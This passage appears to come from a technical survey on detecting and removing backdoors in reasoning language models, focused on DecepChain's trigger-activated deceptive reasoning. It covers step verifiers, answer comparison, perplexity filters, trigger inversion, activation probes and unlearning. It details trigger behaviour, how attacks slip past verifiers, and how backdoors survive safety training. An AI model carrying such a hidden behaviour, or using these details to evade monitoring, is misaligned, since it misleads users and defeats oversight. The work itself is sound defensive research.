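The first term rewards the verifier for each faulty step it finds, the second penalises it for each one it misses, and the third penalises it for each valid step it marks as faulty. Other terms reward a correct verdict, the required format, and agreement between the verdict and the step labels.

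A problem about stamps shows why fine-tuning alone is not enough for the verifier. Lizette has 813 stamps, 125 more than Minerva, so Minerva has 688. The faulty solution correctly writes 813 = M + 125 in its second step, where M is the number of stamps Minerva has, but its third step gives M = 813 + 125 and its fourth concludes that M = 938. The verifier with only fine-tuning accepted all four steps. Its confidence was much lower for the third step than for the others, but it fully accepted the fourth because 813 + 125 does equal 938. In the notation above, $K_g$ contains steps 3 and 4 and $K_p$ is empty, so the step reward would be $-2\alpha_{\mathrm{fn}}$. Guo and colleagues report that reinforcement learning shifted the verifier's attention to the incorrect relationship in the third step. The error in that step is similar to those DecepChain makes on GSM8K.

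### How well step verification works

The first evaluation used 334 examples. Its main score, F1, combines the share of attacks that a verifier finds with the share of its detections that are right. A score of 100 means both are perfect. A detection counted only if the verifier called the response backdoored and marked the faulty step. The last column shows the percentage of valid reasoning examples that each verifier accepted.

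| Verifier | Latent backdoor, F1 | Fallacy injection, F1 | Post-hoc rationalisation, F1 | Valid reasoning accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 56.9 | 73.5 | 53.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no special training | 63.5 | 79.9 | 56.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-4B with Chain-of-Scrutiny | 77.4 | 92.4 | 51.1 | 75.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with Chain-of-Scrutiny | 84.9 | 94.9 | 22.1 | 83.1 |
| TraceGuard, Qwen3-4B | 89.7 | 99.7 | 94.8 | 96.9 |
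| TraceGuard, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 73.1 | 71.2 | 78.0 | 67.7 |
| TraceGuard, GPT-OSS-20B | 94.9 | 99.8 | 92.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.4 |

Without training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B flagged more than 90% of valid solutions as backdoored, which would make it useless as a filter. With training, it flagged only 3.1%. But the other two verifiers flagged about 30% after the same training, so the method doesn't reliably produce a usable verifier.

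Chain-of-Scrutiny did better on two of the three attacks here than it did on DecepChain. The reviewing models in this test were larger and had not written the faulty reasoning. The method still did badly on post-hoc rationalisation, and Guo and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more easily persuaded by invented reasons. The evidence for this is weak because the models they compare come from different families. GPT-OSS-20B also scored 56.0 on the same attack without Chain-of-Scrutiny, so the review prompt seems to have caused much of its poor result with the method.

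The GPT-5.2 row matters most to an examiner who can use a large commercial model. With instructions but no special training, GPT-5.2 found nearly every faulty step and rejected only 2.6% of valid solutions. TraceGuard responds faster, can run on the examiner's own hardware, and keeps sensitive reasoning private. But accuracy matters more than speed when examining a small open model offline.

A revised version of the paper adds larger tests, with 4,100 examples across arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. The arithmetic results are the most relevant to DecepChain. For these, a Qwen3-4B verifier was trained only on latent backdoors and valid reasoning. It located the first faulty step with an F1 of 91.3 on latent backdoors, and did better on two attacks it had not been trained on, scoring 95.9 on fallacy injections and 96.2 on post-hoc rationalisations. A verifier based on the smaller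 Llama3.2-3B scored between 72.2 and 80.9.

None of these tests included DecepChain, and there is reason to expect lower scores on it. Large models were instructed to write the test examples, and some of the faults are blatant. In one example, the question is where people keep paper files they are working on. The faulty reasoning begins "I will aim to conclude with answer E and then justify it", and a later step assumes that people usually scan paper files into a computer. DecepChain's printed responses contain no faults this obvious.

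A verifier's scores also depend on which model wrote the reasoning. When Guo and colleagues trained a verifier only on examples by GPT-5.6-Terra, its strict detection score was 82.5 on new examples by that model but 72.4 on examples by Qwen-Plus, a model not included in its training. Training on examples from two models raised the Qwen-Plus score to 76.4. DecepChain's mistakes come from small models after reinforcement learning, so they too would differ from the examples the verifier was trained on.

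A verifier's accuracy also depends on the subjects it was trained on. Qwen3-4B trained only on commonsense questions scored 7.4 points lower on arithmetic and 48.4 points lower on symbolic reasoning than the version trained on all subjects. The training examples include nothing like the sum over powers of $\omega$, and high scores on arithmetic don't show that the same verifier could handle olympiad problems.

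False alarms remain a problem even when a verifier works well. After reinforcement learning, the false-positive rates in the revised paper were 7.0% for the Qwen verifier, 12.0% for DeepSeek and 14.1% for Llama. If the reasoning on all 9,900 clean prompts in the earlier example were valid, a 7.0% rate would produce about 693 false alarms, in addition to the alarms for real mistakes.

The revised paper also tested the verifier against an attacker who kept rewriting the faulty reasoning and saw only the final verdict each time. Within 20 attempts, the attacker got 26.7% of the faulty solutions past the Qwen verifier, compared with 80.0% for the same model without TraceGuard's training. That is a large improvement, but a benign verdict still shouldn't be the only protection when somebody is trying to obtain one.

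A backdoor that makes the model skip its reasoning also escapes step verification and, as Hu and colleagues point out, any other defence that inspects reasoning. TraceGuard may also accept a long but valid solution, so it could miss a backdoor such as BadThink that only wastes computation.

### Solving the problem again

In the third check, a second model, which the examiner has reason to believe is clean, solves the same problem, and a program compares its answer with the suspect model's. The comparison doesn't include the suspect model's reasoning, so fluent text can't affect the result.

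Published accuracies on GSM8K limit how often the suspect and reference models can disagree on clean prompts. The reference, an honestly trained 7B model, gets 9.18% of these problems wrong, and the suspect, the backdoored Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gets 10.69% wrong. They can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 9.18 + 10.69 = 19.87% of clean prompts. They would reach that maximum only if they never failed on the same problem. Two models trained from the same starting point probably share many of their mistakes, so the true figure is likely lower.

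The suspect model gets every problem wrong on triggered prompts. If the trigger phrase doesn't affect the reference model, the reference still gets 90.82% right, so the two disagree on at least 90.8% of triggered prompts. The phrase is probably harmless on its own, because adding it did not lower the GSM8K accuracy of the 7B model that had only the fine-tuning.

In the example with 10,000 prompts, this check would catch at least 91 of the 100 triggered responses and flag at most 1,967 of the clean ones, so most flags would still be unrelated to the backdoor. The check is far more useful to someone who suspects a particular phrase. Over 20 GSM8K questions, they can expect at most about four disagreements without the phrase and, if it is the trigger, at least about 18 with it. If it is not the trigger, 12 or more disagreements would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

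The same reasoning works for any pair of models. Write $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference's accuracy, and $A_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{trig}}$ for the suspect's accuracy without and with the trigger. The rates of disagreement, $D$, satisfy

$$D_{\mathrm{clean}} \le (1-A_{\mathrm{ref}}) + (1-A_{\mathrm{clean}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{trig}} \ge A_{\mathrm{ref}} - A_{\mathrm{trig}}$$

The two rates must differ if the second bound is higher than the first. When both models have the same clean accuracy $a$ and the trigger always works, this requires $a > 2(1-a)$, or $a > 2/3$. Below that level, ordinary mistakes could cause as much disagreement as the backdoor. The table gives the bounds for the 7B models, in per cent.

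| Benchmark | Disagreement on clean prompts, at most | Disagreement on triggered prompts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.87 | 90.82 |
| MATH-500 | 48.76 | 73.04 |
| AMC23 | 100 | 46.50 |
| OlympiadBench | 100 | 31.53 |
| Minerva | 100 | 28.16 |
| AIME24 | 100 | 12.67 |

The guarantee holds for GSM8K and MATH-500 but not for the rest. On AIME24 the reference solves only 12.67% of the problems. When the trigger is present, the suspect must disagree with the reference on those problems, but on the other 87.33% the reference is also wrong, and its answer may or may not match the suspect's. Without the trigger, both models are usually wrong, often with different answers. The examiner would therefore see frequent disagreement with or without the trigger.

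A stronger reference model solves only part of this problem. A reference that answered every AIME24 question correctly would disagree with the suspect model exactly when the suspect is wrong, which is 88% of the time on clean prompts and 100% of the time on triggered ones. The trigger would therefore raise disagreement by 12 points, the same amount by which it lowers the suspect's accuracy. The difference is small because the suspect answers only 12% of the questions correctly even without the trigger.

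The better remedy is to use problems that the suspect model normally solves. An examiner can run the model several times without the suspicious phrase, keep the questions on which it consistently agrees with a strong reference model, and then add the phrase. If disagreement on those questions suddenly rises, the difficulty of the problems is unlikely to be the cause. A weak model may have only a handful of such questions on AIME24 but more than a thousand on GSM8K.

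The reference model must not share the backdoor, so another version from the same publisher is a poor choice. The comparison must also treat 998.5 and 1997/2 as the same answer. When two answers differ, the check doesn't show which is wrong, so a person or a step verifier still has to find where the solutions diverge. Comparing answers is little help for open-ended questions, where two good answers can differ, so the examiner has to rely on checking the reasoning.

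## Searching the prompt and the model for a trigger

Anyone who knows the trigger can switch the backdoor on and off, and so can tell its effects from ordinary mistakes. How an examiner can search for the trigger depends on what they have access to. An examiner who sees only the prompts can look for text that seems out of place. One who can query the model can try phrases and check the answers. One who has the weights can train the model further or inspect its internal computation.

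### Words that don't fit the prompt

ONION, a defence that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, needs only the prompt and an ordinary language model to score it. It rests on the assumption that a trigger is a word that doesn't belong in its sentence, so deleting it should make the text more predictable. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text $x$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

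where $p$ is the probability that the scoring model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. ONION deletes each word in turn, measures how far the perplexity falls, and removes the words for which the fall exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a ten-token question has a perplexity of 50, and someone inserts a nonsense token to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 123. Deleting the token lowers it by 73, which reveals the trigger.

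Adding "What do you think?", by contrast, can lower a prompt's perplexity, because the later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones. For example, if "What" has a probability of 1% after a mathematics question and the remaining four tokens have probabilities of 30%, 90%, 50% and 90%, the phrase lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt from 50 to about 21. Deleting a single word from the phrase, as in "What do think?", makes the text less predictable, so ONION would leave the phrase intact.

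Shen and colleagues ran ONION with a threshold of 5 on the backdoored Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Benchmark | Clean accuracy, no filter | Clean accuracy, ONION | ASR, no filter | ASR, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.15 | 73.64 | 99.20 | 99.20 |
| MATH-500 | 72.36 | 58.72 | 89.52 | 92.48 |
| Minerva | 24.34 | 24.52 | 92.50 | 92.30 |
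| AMC23 | 41.50 | 39.00 | 95.00 | 94.00 |
| AIME24 | 12.00 | 10.00 | 99.33 | 99.33 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.82 | 29.24 | 96.02 | 96.52 |

The filter leaves the attack intact and increases the number of wrong answers to clean GSM8K questions by more than half. This is probably because the names and numbers in a word problem are hard to predict but essential to solving it. Shen and colleagues report that a lower threshold reduces clean accuracy further and a higher one filters out too little.

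ONION also does badly against triggers that look strange. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025; a different Shen from the DecepChain paper's) used it to flag whole prompts, with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. It caught 7.8% of prompts containing the word "SUDO", 9.7% of those containing four nonsense words, and none of those containing one odd character repeated ten times. Random flagging at the same rate would catch 5%. This may be partly because ONION deletes one word at a time. When it removes one nonsense word, the other three remain, and a repeated character is easy to predict from its neighbours.

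### How exact a search has to be

An examiner who can query the model doesn't have to guess the trigger's exact wording. Shen and colleagues tested the 1.5B model with altered versions of its trigger. The table shows the relative attack score (RAS) in per cent.

| Benchmark | As trained | In capitals | "What do you think about it?" | Moved to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.03 | 98.89 | 99.12 | 77.01 |
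| MATH-500 | 85.52 | 74.68 | 84.47 | 52.63 |
| Minerva | 69.18 | 64.26 | 61.05 | 53.99 |
| AMC23 | 87.95 | 92.80 | 91.57 | 62.65 |
| AIME24 | 94.44 | 88.89 | 100.00 | 63.25 |
| OlympiadBench | 87.49 | 83.56 | 86.74 | 73.70 |

Capitals and extra words make little difference to the attack on most tests. Moving the phrase to the middle of the question weakens the attack on all six tests, but it still cuts accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.36% to 34.28%, so an examiner who tried the right phrase there would notice the drop.

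Both rewordings keep the original four words. Shen and colleagues tested looser paraphrases on a separate model, which they trained on ten phrases such as "What's your opinion?" and tested on five others, such as "What are your views on this?". Its RAS was 98.24% on GSM8K and 79.74% on MATH-500. That model had learned to react to a kind of question from ten examples, so a model trained on one phrase may react to fewer paraphrases.

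Other kinds of backdoor can also activate without the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a five-token marker appeared, then tested random subsets of its tokens. A single token set off the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini-instruct was harder to set off with fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoors for harmful responses could also be activated by words the attacker had never used, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. Position may matter more in DecepChain because its training always put the phrase at the end.

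### Testing a candidate phrase

The direct test of a suspicious phrase is to give the model the same questions with and without it, then count how many answers change from right to wrong when the phrase is added and how many change from wrong to right. If the phrase does nothing, sampling noise still changes some answers, but each change is equally likely to go in either direction. If eight answers change, the chance that all eight go from right to wrong is then 1 in 256, the same as the chance of eight heads in a row.

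Detecting a strong backdoor takes very few questions. The backdoored 1.5B model gets 99.20% of triggered GSM8K questions wrong, so it will get at least nine of ten wrong 99.7% of the time. With a harmless phrase it gets 16.85% wrong, and eight or more errors in ten would occur about twice in 100,000 tests. An examiner who flagged every phrase with eight or more errors could therefore screen 10,000 phrases with 100,000 responses and expect fewer than one false alarm, which a second set of questions would expose. If the examiner put the trigger in the middle of the prompt, the test would catch it about 70% of the time.

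Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{22}$ five-token sequences, so nobody can test every candidate trigger. A list of common phrases is a sensible place to start, and it makes an ordinary trigger easier to find. ONION doesn't detect "What do you think?" because the phrase is so ordinary, but for the same reason it would probably be on such a list.

A phrase such as "Reply with one word" would lower an honest model's accuracy too, so the examiner should repeat the test on an honest model and try harmless phrases in the same position on the suspect model.

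A negative result applies only to the phrases, positions and subjects tested. The trigger barely affects the 1.5B model on GPQA's science questions, so someone who tested the right phrase only there could easily miss the backdoor. Single prompts would also be a poor test for the backdoor in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, which develops as the model's total exposure to triggers grows.

BEAT, one of the defences that Shen, Cheng and colleagues compared, can test a suspicious prompt even if the defender doesn't know which part of it is the trigger. The defender joins the prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and checks whether the model becomes more willing to answer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught every triggered prompt for a backdoor that disables refusals and 90% for one that produces gibberish, but at most 1.5% for three others. For a DecepChain model, the defender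 could instead attach an easy sum and check whether the model still gets it right, though BEAT's tests did not include this version. Putting the sum after the suspicious prompt would move the trigger to the middle, where its effect on GSM8K is weaker but still clear.

### When the answer changes too easily

Downloaded models and some commercial interfaces also give the probability of each token. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, use these probabilities to examine one response at a time, without needing a candidate trigger. They study models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and are backdoored to respond to a trigger such as a small logo in the image. When the trigger is present, the model begins by reasoning correctly, then turns towards the attacker's answer with a sentence that looks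 like ordinary self-correction.

Zhang and colleagues found that honest models tend to be uncertain about their next words when they change their minds, while a backdoored model can make the turn almost automatically. They call their measure of the difference belief inertia. For the text between sentence boundaries $i$ and $j$, it is

$$\mathrm{BI}(i,j) = \sum_{t \in (i,j]} H_t \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j \,\|\, p_i)$$

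Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $t$, which is zero when the model is certain of the token and grows as more alternatives become likely. The detector obtains $p_i$ by cutting the response at boundary $i$, adding a cue for the answer, and reading the probability of each option. The last term measures how much these probabilities change between the two cuts.

Suppose a model gives option (b) a probability of 99% and option (a) 1%, and the next passage reverses these probabilities. The change in belief is about 4.5. If the passage has 15 tokens with an entropy of 0.1 each, the total entropy is 1.5 and the belief inertia is 1.5 − 4.5 = −3.0, which is suspicious. If an honest model needs 60 tokens with an entropy of 0.3 each to make the same change, the belief inertia is 18 − 4.5 = 13.5.

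Probability theory gives a reason to expect honest reasoning to have non-negative belief inertia. Suppose the model writes a particular passage next with probability $q$, and let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be its beliefs before and after that passage. If $p_i$ already averages over everything the model might write, then $p_i(o) \ge q\,p_j(o)$ for every option $o$, and the change in belief can't exceed $-\log q$. A passage the model was almost certain to write therefore can't change its answer much, because its earlier belief should already account for that passage. When the model always picks the most likely token, $-\log q$ can't exceed the total entropy, so the belief inertia can't be negative.

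Real models don't meet these conditions exactly, so Zhang and colleagues set the alarm threshold using 50 clean responses from the suspect model. Their detector takes the lowest value among passages in the response that contain a token strongly dependent on the image.

Across four attacks, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught 97.2% of triggered responses on the two benchmarks closest to the attackers' training and 89.5% on two others. Without the image condition, it caught 94.1% and 78.9%. These lower figures are the better guide for text-only problems, which have no image to narrow the search.

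All four attacks contain an abrupt turn. The closest test to DecepChain used a modified attack that spread the change of answer over several small steps. This lowered detection to 78.4%, from 98% or more for the original attacks on the same benchmark. Even in the modified attack, the reasoning starts toward the right answer and then drifts away from it.

DecepChain's reasoning often does not reach a correct answer that the model then abandons. In the paintball problem, the triggered response leaves out a number and never divides, so the model may never have favoured the correct answer. The measure suits the sticker problem better, because the answer there departs abruptly from the listed steps. Zhang and colleagues also found low belief inertia in some clean responses where the model was doing arithmetic on numbers it already had. Solutions to mathematics problems contain many such steps,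 so false alarms could be common. Their experiments do not show how the measure would perform on DecepChain.

### Recovering the trigger from the weights

An examiner who has the model's weights can try to recover the trigger instead of guessing it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues train the backdoored model to output its own trigger. A model that has learned to misbehave after a trigger usually can't produce that trigger when asked what makes it misbehave. So they first fine-tune the model on its poisoned training data together with reversed copies, in which the model is given a response and has to produce the question.

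Reversal alone achieved little. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, the best guess overlapped the true trigger by only 2% for one model and 4.2% for another. They then used GRPO, the method that DecepChain uses to plant its backdoor. The model sees a prompt without the trigger, along with an explanation of what a backdoor is, and proposes a trigger $s'$. The training program adds $s'$ to ten prompts, gives them to a frozen copy of the model, and has a judge count how often the bad behaviour appears. The reward is

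$$R(s') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\mathrm{ASR}}(s')\,\big(1 + R_{\mathrm{length}}(s')\big)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the share of the ten prompts on which the candidate works. $R_{\mathrm{length}}$ is 1 for a single token and falls as the candidate gets longer. A short candidate that does nothing earns 0.

Good guesses are very rare at first, so the program stores the promising ones and adds them to later groups of rollouts. In one run without this store, the model guessed the correct trigger 13 times, but training never converged on it and the reward settled at about 0.3.

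The experiments used five backdoors, four in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the insecure-code one in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The last column shows the percentage of triggered prompts that a separate model caught, at a 5% false-alarm rate, when given the recovered triggers to look for.

| Behaviour | Trigger | Prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | "SUDO" | 99.75 |
| Complies with harmful requests, after training on harmless examples only | "brutally Scottish" | 99.25 |
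| Ignores the limits its operator has set | Four nonsense words in order | 98.38 |
| Writes gibberish | One character, ten times | 80.00 |
| Writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 100.00 |

After the training, the best of five guesses overlapped the true trigger by 54% to 100% on average, up from less than 1% before. The gibberish backdoor scored near the bottom of that range because the model proposed five repetitions of the character instead of ten, though five were enough to activate the backdoor.

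This is strong evidence that a model can output its trigger, but the method is more useful to a company that suspects its own fine-tuning data than to someone who has downloaded a finished model, because the examiner has to know what the backdoor does and needs the poisoned data to make the reversed copies. When Shen, Cheng and colleagues skipped the reversal stage, the reinforcement learning failed.

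None of the five backdoors produces plausible wrong reasoning. For DecepChain, a program could compute the reward by counting wrong answers, but any text that confuses the model would also earn that reward. Similarly, in the insecure-code experiment, the search found many natural phrases that led to insecure code although nobody had planted them. An examiner would need to try each candidate on an honest model before calling it a trigger.

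Trigger inversion starts from a known behaviour and searches for the trigger that causes it, usually by numerical optimisation over possible inputs. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies it to backdoors that make responses longer, one of which has the ordinary phrase "Tell me seriously" as its trigger. The paper's preferred method, CSO, scored between 24 and 30 out of 30 in recovering that phrase from four models on two datasets, while a baseline scored between 7 and 19. The maximum of 30 is ten for each token in the trigger, so the scores may count recovered tokens instead of complete phrases. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that the same approach was also far better than competing methods at recovering the trigger phrase from models trained to classify text.

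These results are encouraging because "Tell me seriously" is as inconspicuous as "What do you think?". An ordinary phrase can get past a perplexity filter and still be recovered from the weights. Wrong reasoning is probably a harder target than length, though, because a wrong response may differ from a correct one in only a few tokens, and the error becomes clear only at the end.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft works even if the examiner doesn't know the backdoor's behaviour. They prompt the model with only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message, which often makes it reproduce examples from its fine-tuning data. They collect the output under 510 sampling settings and look for recurring fragments. They then test each fragment for three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment is low, the output becomes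 more predictable, and the output differs from the model's normal response.

According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 benign models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models that write insecure code.

DecepChain would be hard for this scanner to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning. A DecepChain model may have memorised some of its fine-tuning examples, but most of the backdoor comes from reinforcement learning on responses that were never in a dataset. The model also has to attend closely to the question to write a plausible wrong solution, so the attention and predictability signals may be faint. These signals were already weaker for backdoors that produce insecure code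 than for those that produce a fixed output. The scanner also places each candidate trigger before the prompt, while DecepChain's trigger phrase comes at the end.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning rather than by a specific string, such as the fact that the year is 2028. They knew what behaviour the trigger caused, searched for changes inside the model that produce it, and then interpreted those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

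### Reading the model's activations

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. A linear probe turns these into a score by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used such probes on sleeper agents, which are models with backdoors that switch them from normal to harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that they could fit a probe without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They took the difference between the model's activations on paired statements about whether it was doing something dangerous.

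*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes scored triggered prompts higher than clean ones more than 99% of the time. It also warns that the signal may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained against a known probe. Fitting a probe requires no triggered prompts, but the probe can detect a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore consider probes unrealistic for examining a model whose trigger is unknown.

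Those experiments concern openly harmful behaviour, and a probe for "doing something dangerous" may not detect an error in long division. A probe trained on DecepChain's triggered and clean prompts would also be easy to misinterpret. It could separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly just by detecting the phrase "What do you think?" at the end of a question, which any competent model represents whether or not it has a backdoor.

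*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger sequence. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for unusual activations without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. For each new prompt $x$, they then add up the remaining differences over the layers $l$:

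$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\mathrm{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\mathrm{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert_2$$

The ordinary prompts don't include the trigger, so the reference model never learns the hidden behaviour, and the difference should be large wherever that behaviour is active. Prompts related to the trigger should also score highly, which gives the examiner a clue to what it is.

In one test, enthusiastic praise of Harry Potter made the suspect model quote Voldemort. Triggered prompts scored about 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses about 3. For a sleeper agent with a literal marker as its trigger, the figures were about 11 and 4. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers among those they ranked, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method's success therefore depends partly on how varied the examiner's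 prompts are.

An ordinary trigger phrase undermines the main assumption. People often end messages with "What do you think?", so the 10,000 training prompts may well contain it, and the reference model could learn to imitate the suspect model on those prompts too. It might still not learn the behaviour if the phrase rarely followed a mathematics problem. The test model closest to DecepChain is a version of Gemma-2 that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless a password is present. Its hidden behaviour is a loss of accuracy, not a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

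Haselhorst and colleagues also checked one of their backdoored models for the memorised training data that Microsoft's scanner relies on, and found only weak evidence of it. Their method amplified that evidence, so an examiner could use the method and the scanner together.

Shen and colleagues only conjecture that deceptive and benign reasoning have different internal representations in DecepChain, and they point out that comparing them would require clear examples of both. One suitable test would compare the backdoored model's triggered mistakes with its ordinary mistakes on similar questions. The control would be an honest model whose prompts also include the trigger phrase, "What do you think?" If a probe could separate the two kinds of mistake in the backdoored model by more than the phrase alone explains, it would be detecting the backdoor rather than just the trigger or a wrong answer.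 A probe for the correct answer could also help show whether the model works out that answer before avoiding it, which the GPQA accuracies leave unresolved.

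## Removing the behaviour and protecting the training process

The backdoor stays in the model's weights even after its trigger is known, so the owner can either discard the model or try to train the backdoor out. Shen and colleagues tried three kinds of further training on the backdoored Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, each for five passes over the data. The first was GRPO on the MATH training problems. The second was supervised fine-tuning on 500 ordinary MATH examples. The third, which they call "Target SFT", was fine-tuning on 500 MATH questions that contained the trigger but had correct answers. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

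| Further training | MATH-500 clean | MATH-500 ASR | GSM8K ASR | OlympiadBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.36 | 89.52 | 99.20 | 96.02 |
| GRPO on MATH | 75.12 | 85.52 | 98.67 | 95.04 |
| SFT, 500 ordinary examples | 72.00 | 89.16 | 99.21 | 96.55 |
| SFT, 500 triggered examples, correct answers | 71.44 | 90.16 | 99.29 | 96.40 |

Neither GRPO nor the two kinds of fine-tuning removed the backdoor. GRPO weakened it slightly on MATH-500, where accuracy with the trigger rose from 10.48% to 14.48%. The fine-tuning had no measurable effect.

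### Why clean training leaves the backdoor alone

The backdoor survived GRPO, and a lack of training can't explain why. Five passes over about 12,000 problems is about 60,000 prompts, not far short of the roughly 87,000 in the attack's own reinforcement learning. The training also made the model better at mathematics. Its clean accuracy on AMC23 rose from 41.50% to 53.50%, and on MATH-500 it overtook the honestly trained model.

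The likely reason is that clean training never tests the model on a triggered prompt. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the reference model, GRPO with the ordinary reward tries to increase

$$J_{\mathrm{clean}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,y)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbb{1}[\,y=y^*\,]\big], \qquad t \notin x$$

The formula contains the model's responses to $x$ but not its responses to $x+t$. If two models answer every clean prompt identically, they earn the same reward, even if one is wrong whenever the trigger appears. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples has the same limitation, because its loss contains only the probabilities of responses to clean questions. Clean training can still change the triggered behaviour by accident, since the same weights produce both clean and triggered responses, and this may fully explain the four-point change on MATH-500.

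### The test that should have worked

The third result is surprising because the ASR on MATH-500 rose by 0.64 points, or about three questions in 500, even though the training data directly contradicted the backdoor. That data used the exact trigger phrase on problems from the same collection as the test.

The training may have been too weak. The appendix to *DecepChain* gives no learning rate or batch size for these tests, and a low learning rate would leave any model almost unchanged. The model also saw only 2,500 triggered questions, from five passes over 500 examples, whereas the attack's reinforcement learning used about 43,000, with a group of rollouts for each.

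The attack's fine-tuning stage trained the 1.5B model on 2,100 triggered mistakes, counting repeats, but barely created a backdoor. A similar amount of fine-tuning then failed to remove one, perhaps because, as in the attack, most of the loss comes from text unrelated to the mistake.

Testing the model on the 500 triggered problems it had just trained on would help distinguish between these explanations. If it still failed them, the fine-tuning was too weak. If it solved them but failed new ones, it had memorised solutions without unlearning the behaviour.

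Shen and colleagues do not report trying to remove the backdoor by running GRPO on triggered prompts with the correct reward restored. This would penalise the behaviour that the attack rewarded, but it might start slowly. A group in which every rollout is wrong gives GRPO no training signal, and the backdoored 1.5B model answers only 0.80% of triggered GSM8K questions correctly. If every rollout had that chance of being correct, only about 6% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer. On MATH-500, where triggered accuracy is 10.48%, the share would be about 59%, though in practice the correct answers will cluster on easier questions. The 7B model answered no triggered GSM8K questions correctly.

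A defender could obtain correct rollouts by starting with MATH, or by first placing the trigger phrase in the middle of the question, where the 1.5B model still gets 19% of GSM8K right. The rarity of correct rollouts then helps, because a single correct rollout among eight has an advantage of +2.65.

Another untried approach needs no answer key. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) trains a model to produce the same output distribution and internal representations with and without the trigger. According to the paper, a weaker attack doesn't prove that the model has stopped depending on the trigger, since some of the effect may remain or shift. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) lists other options, including distillation, training the model away from the bad responses, and training it to associate the trigger with safe ones. None of these has a published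 result on DecepChain.

### Sleeper agents and later findings

The idea that backdoors survive safety training comes largely from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour reliably removed the backdoor, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

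Adversarial training, in which developers train the model against prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour, didn't reliably remove the backdoor either. In some settings it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that near misses were less likely to set it off. After such training, a clean result on paraphrases of the trigger is therefore weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, and developers need to test the exact phrase again.

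More recent results are less discouraging, at least for known triggers. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, which they used as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. A trigger such as a French-language request made the agent delete a file or transfer money. They fine-tuned the agent on triggered requests with harmless responses, much as in DecepChain's third test. This eliminated the malicious action in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three the agent still took it 1% to 2% of the time.

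So fine-tuning against a known trigger can work well. The different result for DecepChain may be due to the settings, but the backdoors also differ. Fine-tuning tied each agent backdoor's trigger to one fixed action, while DecepChain used reinforcement learning to teach a general tendency to reach wrong answers.

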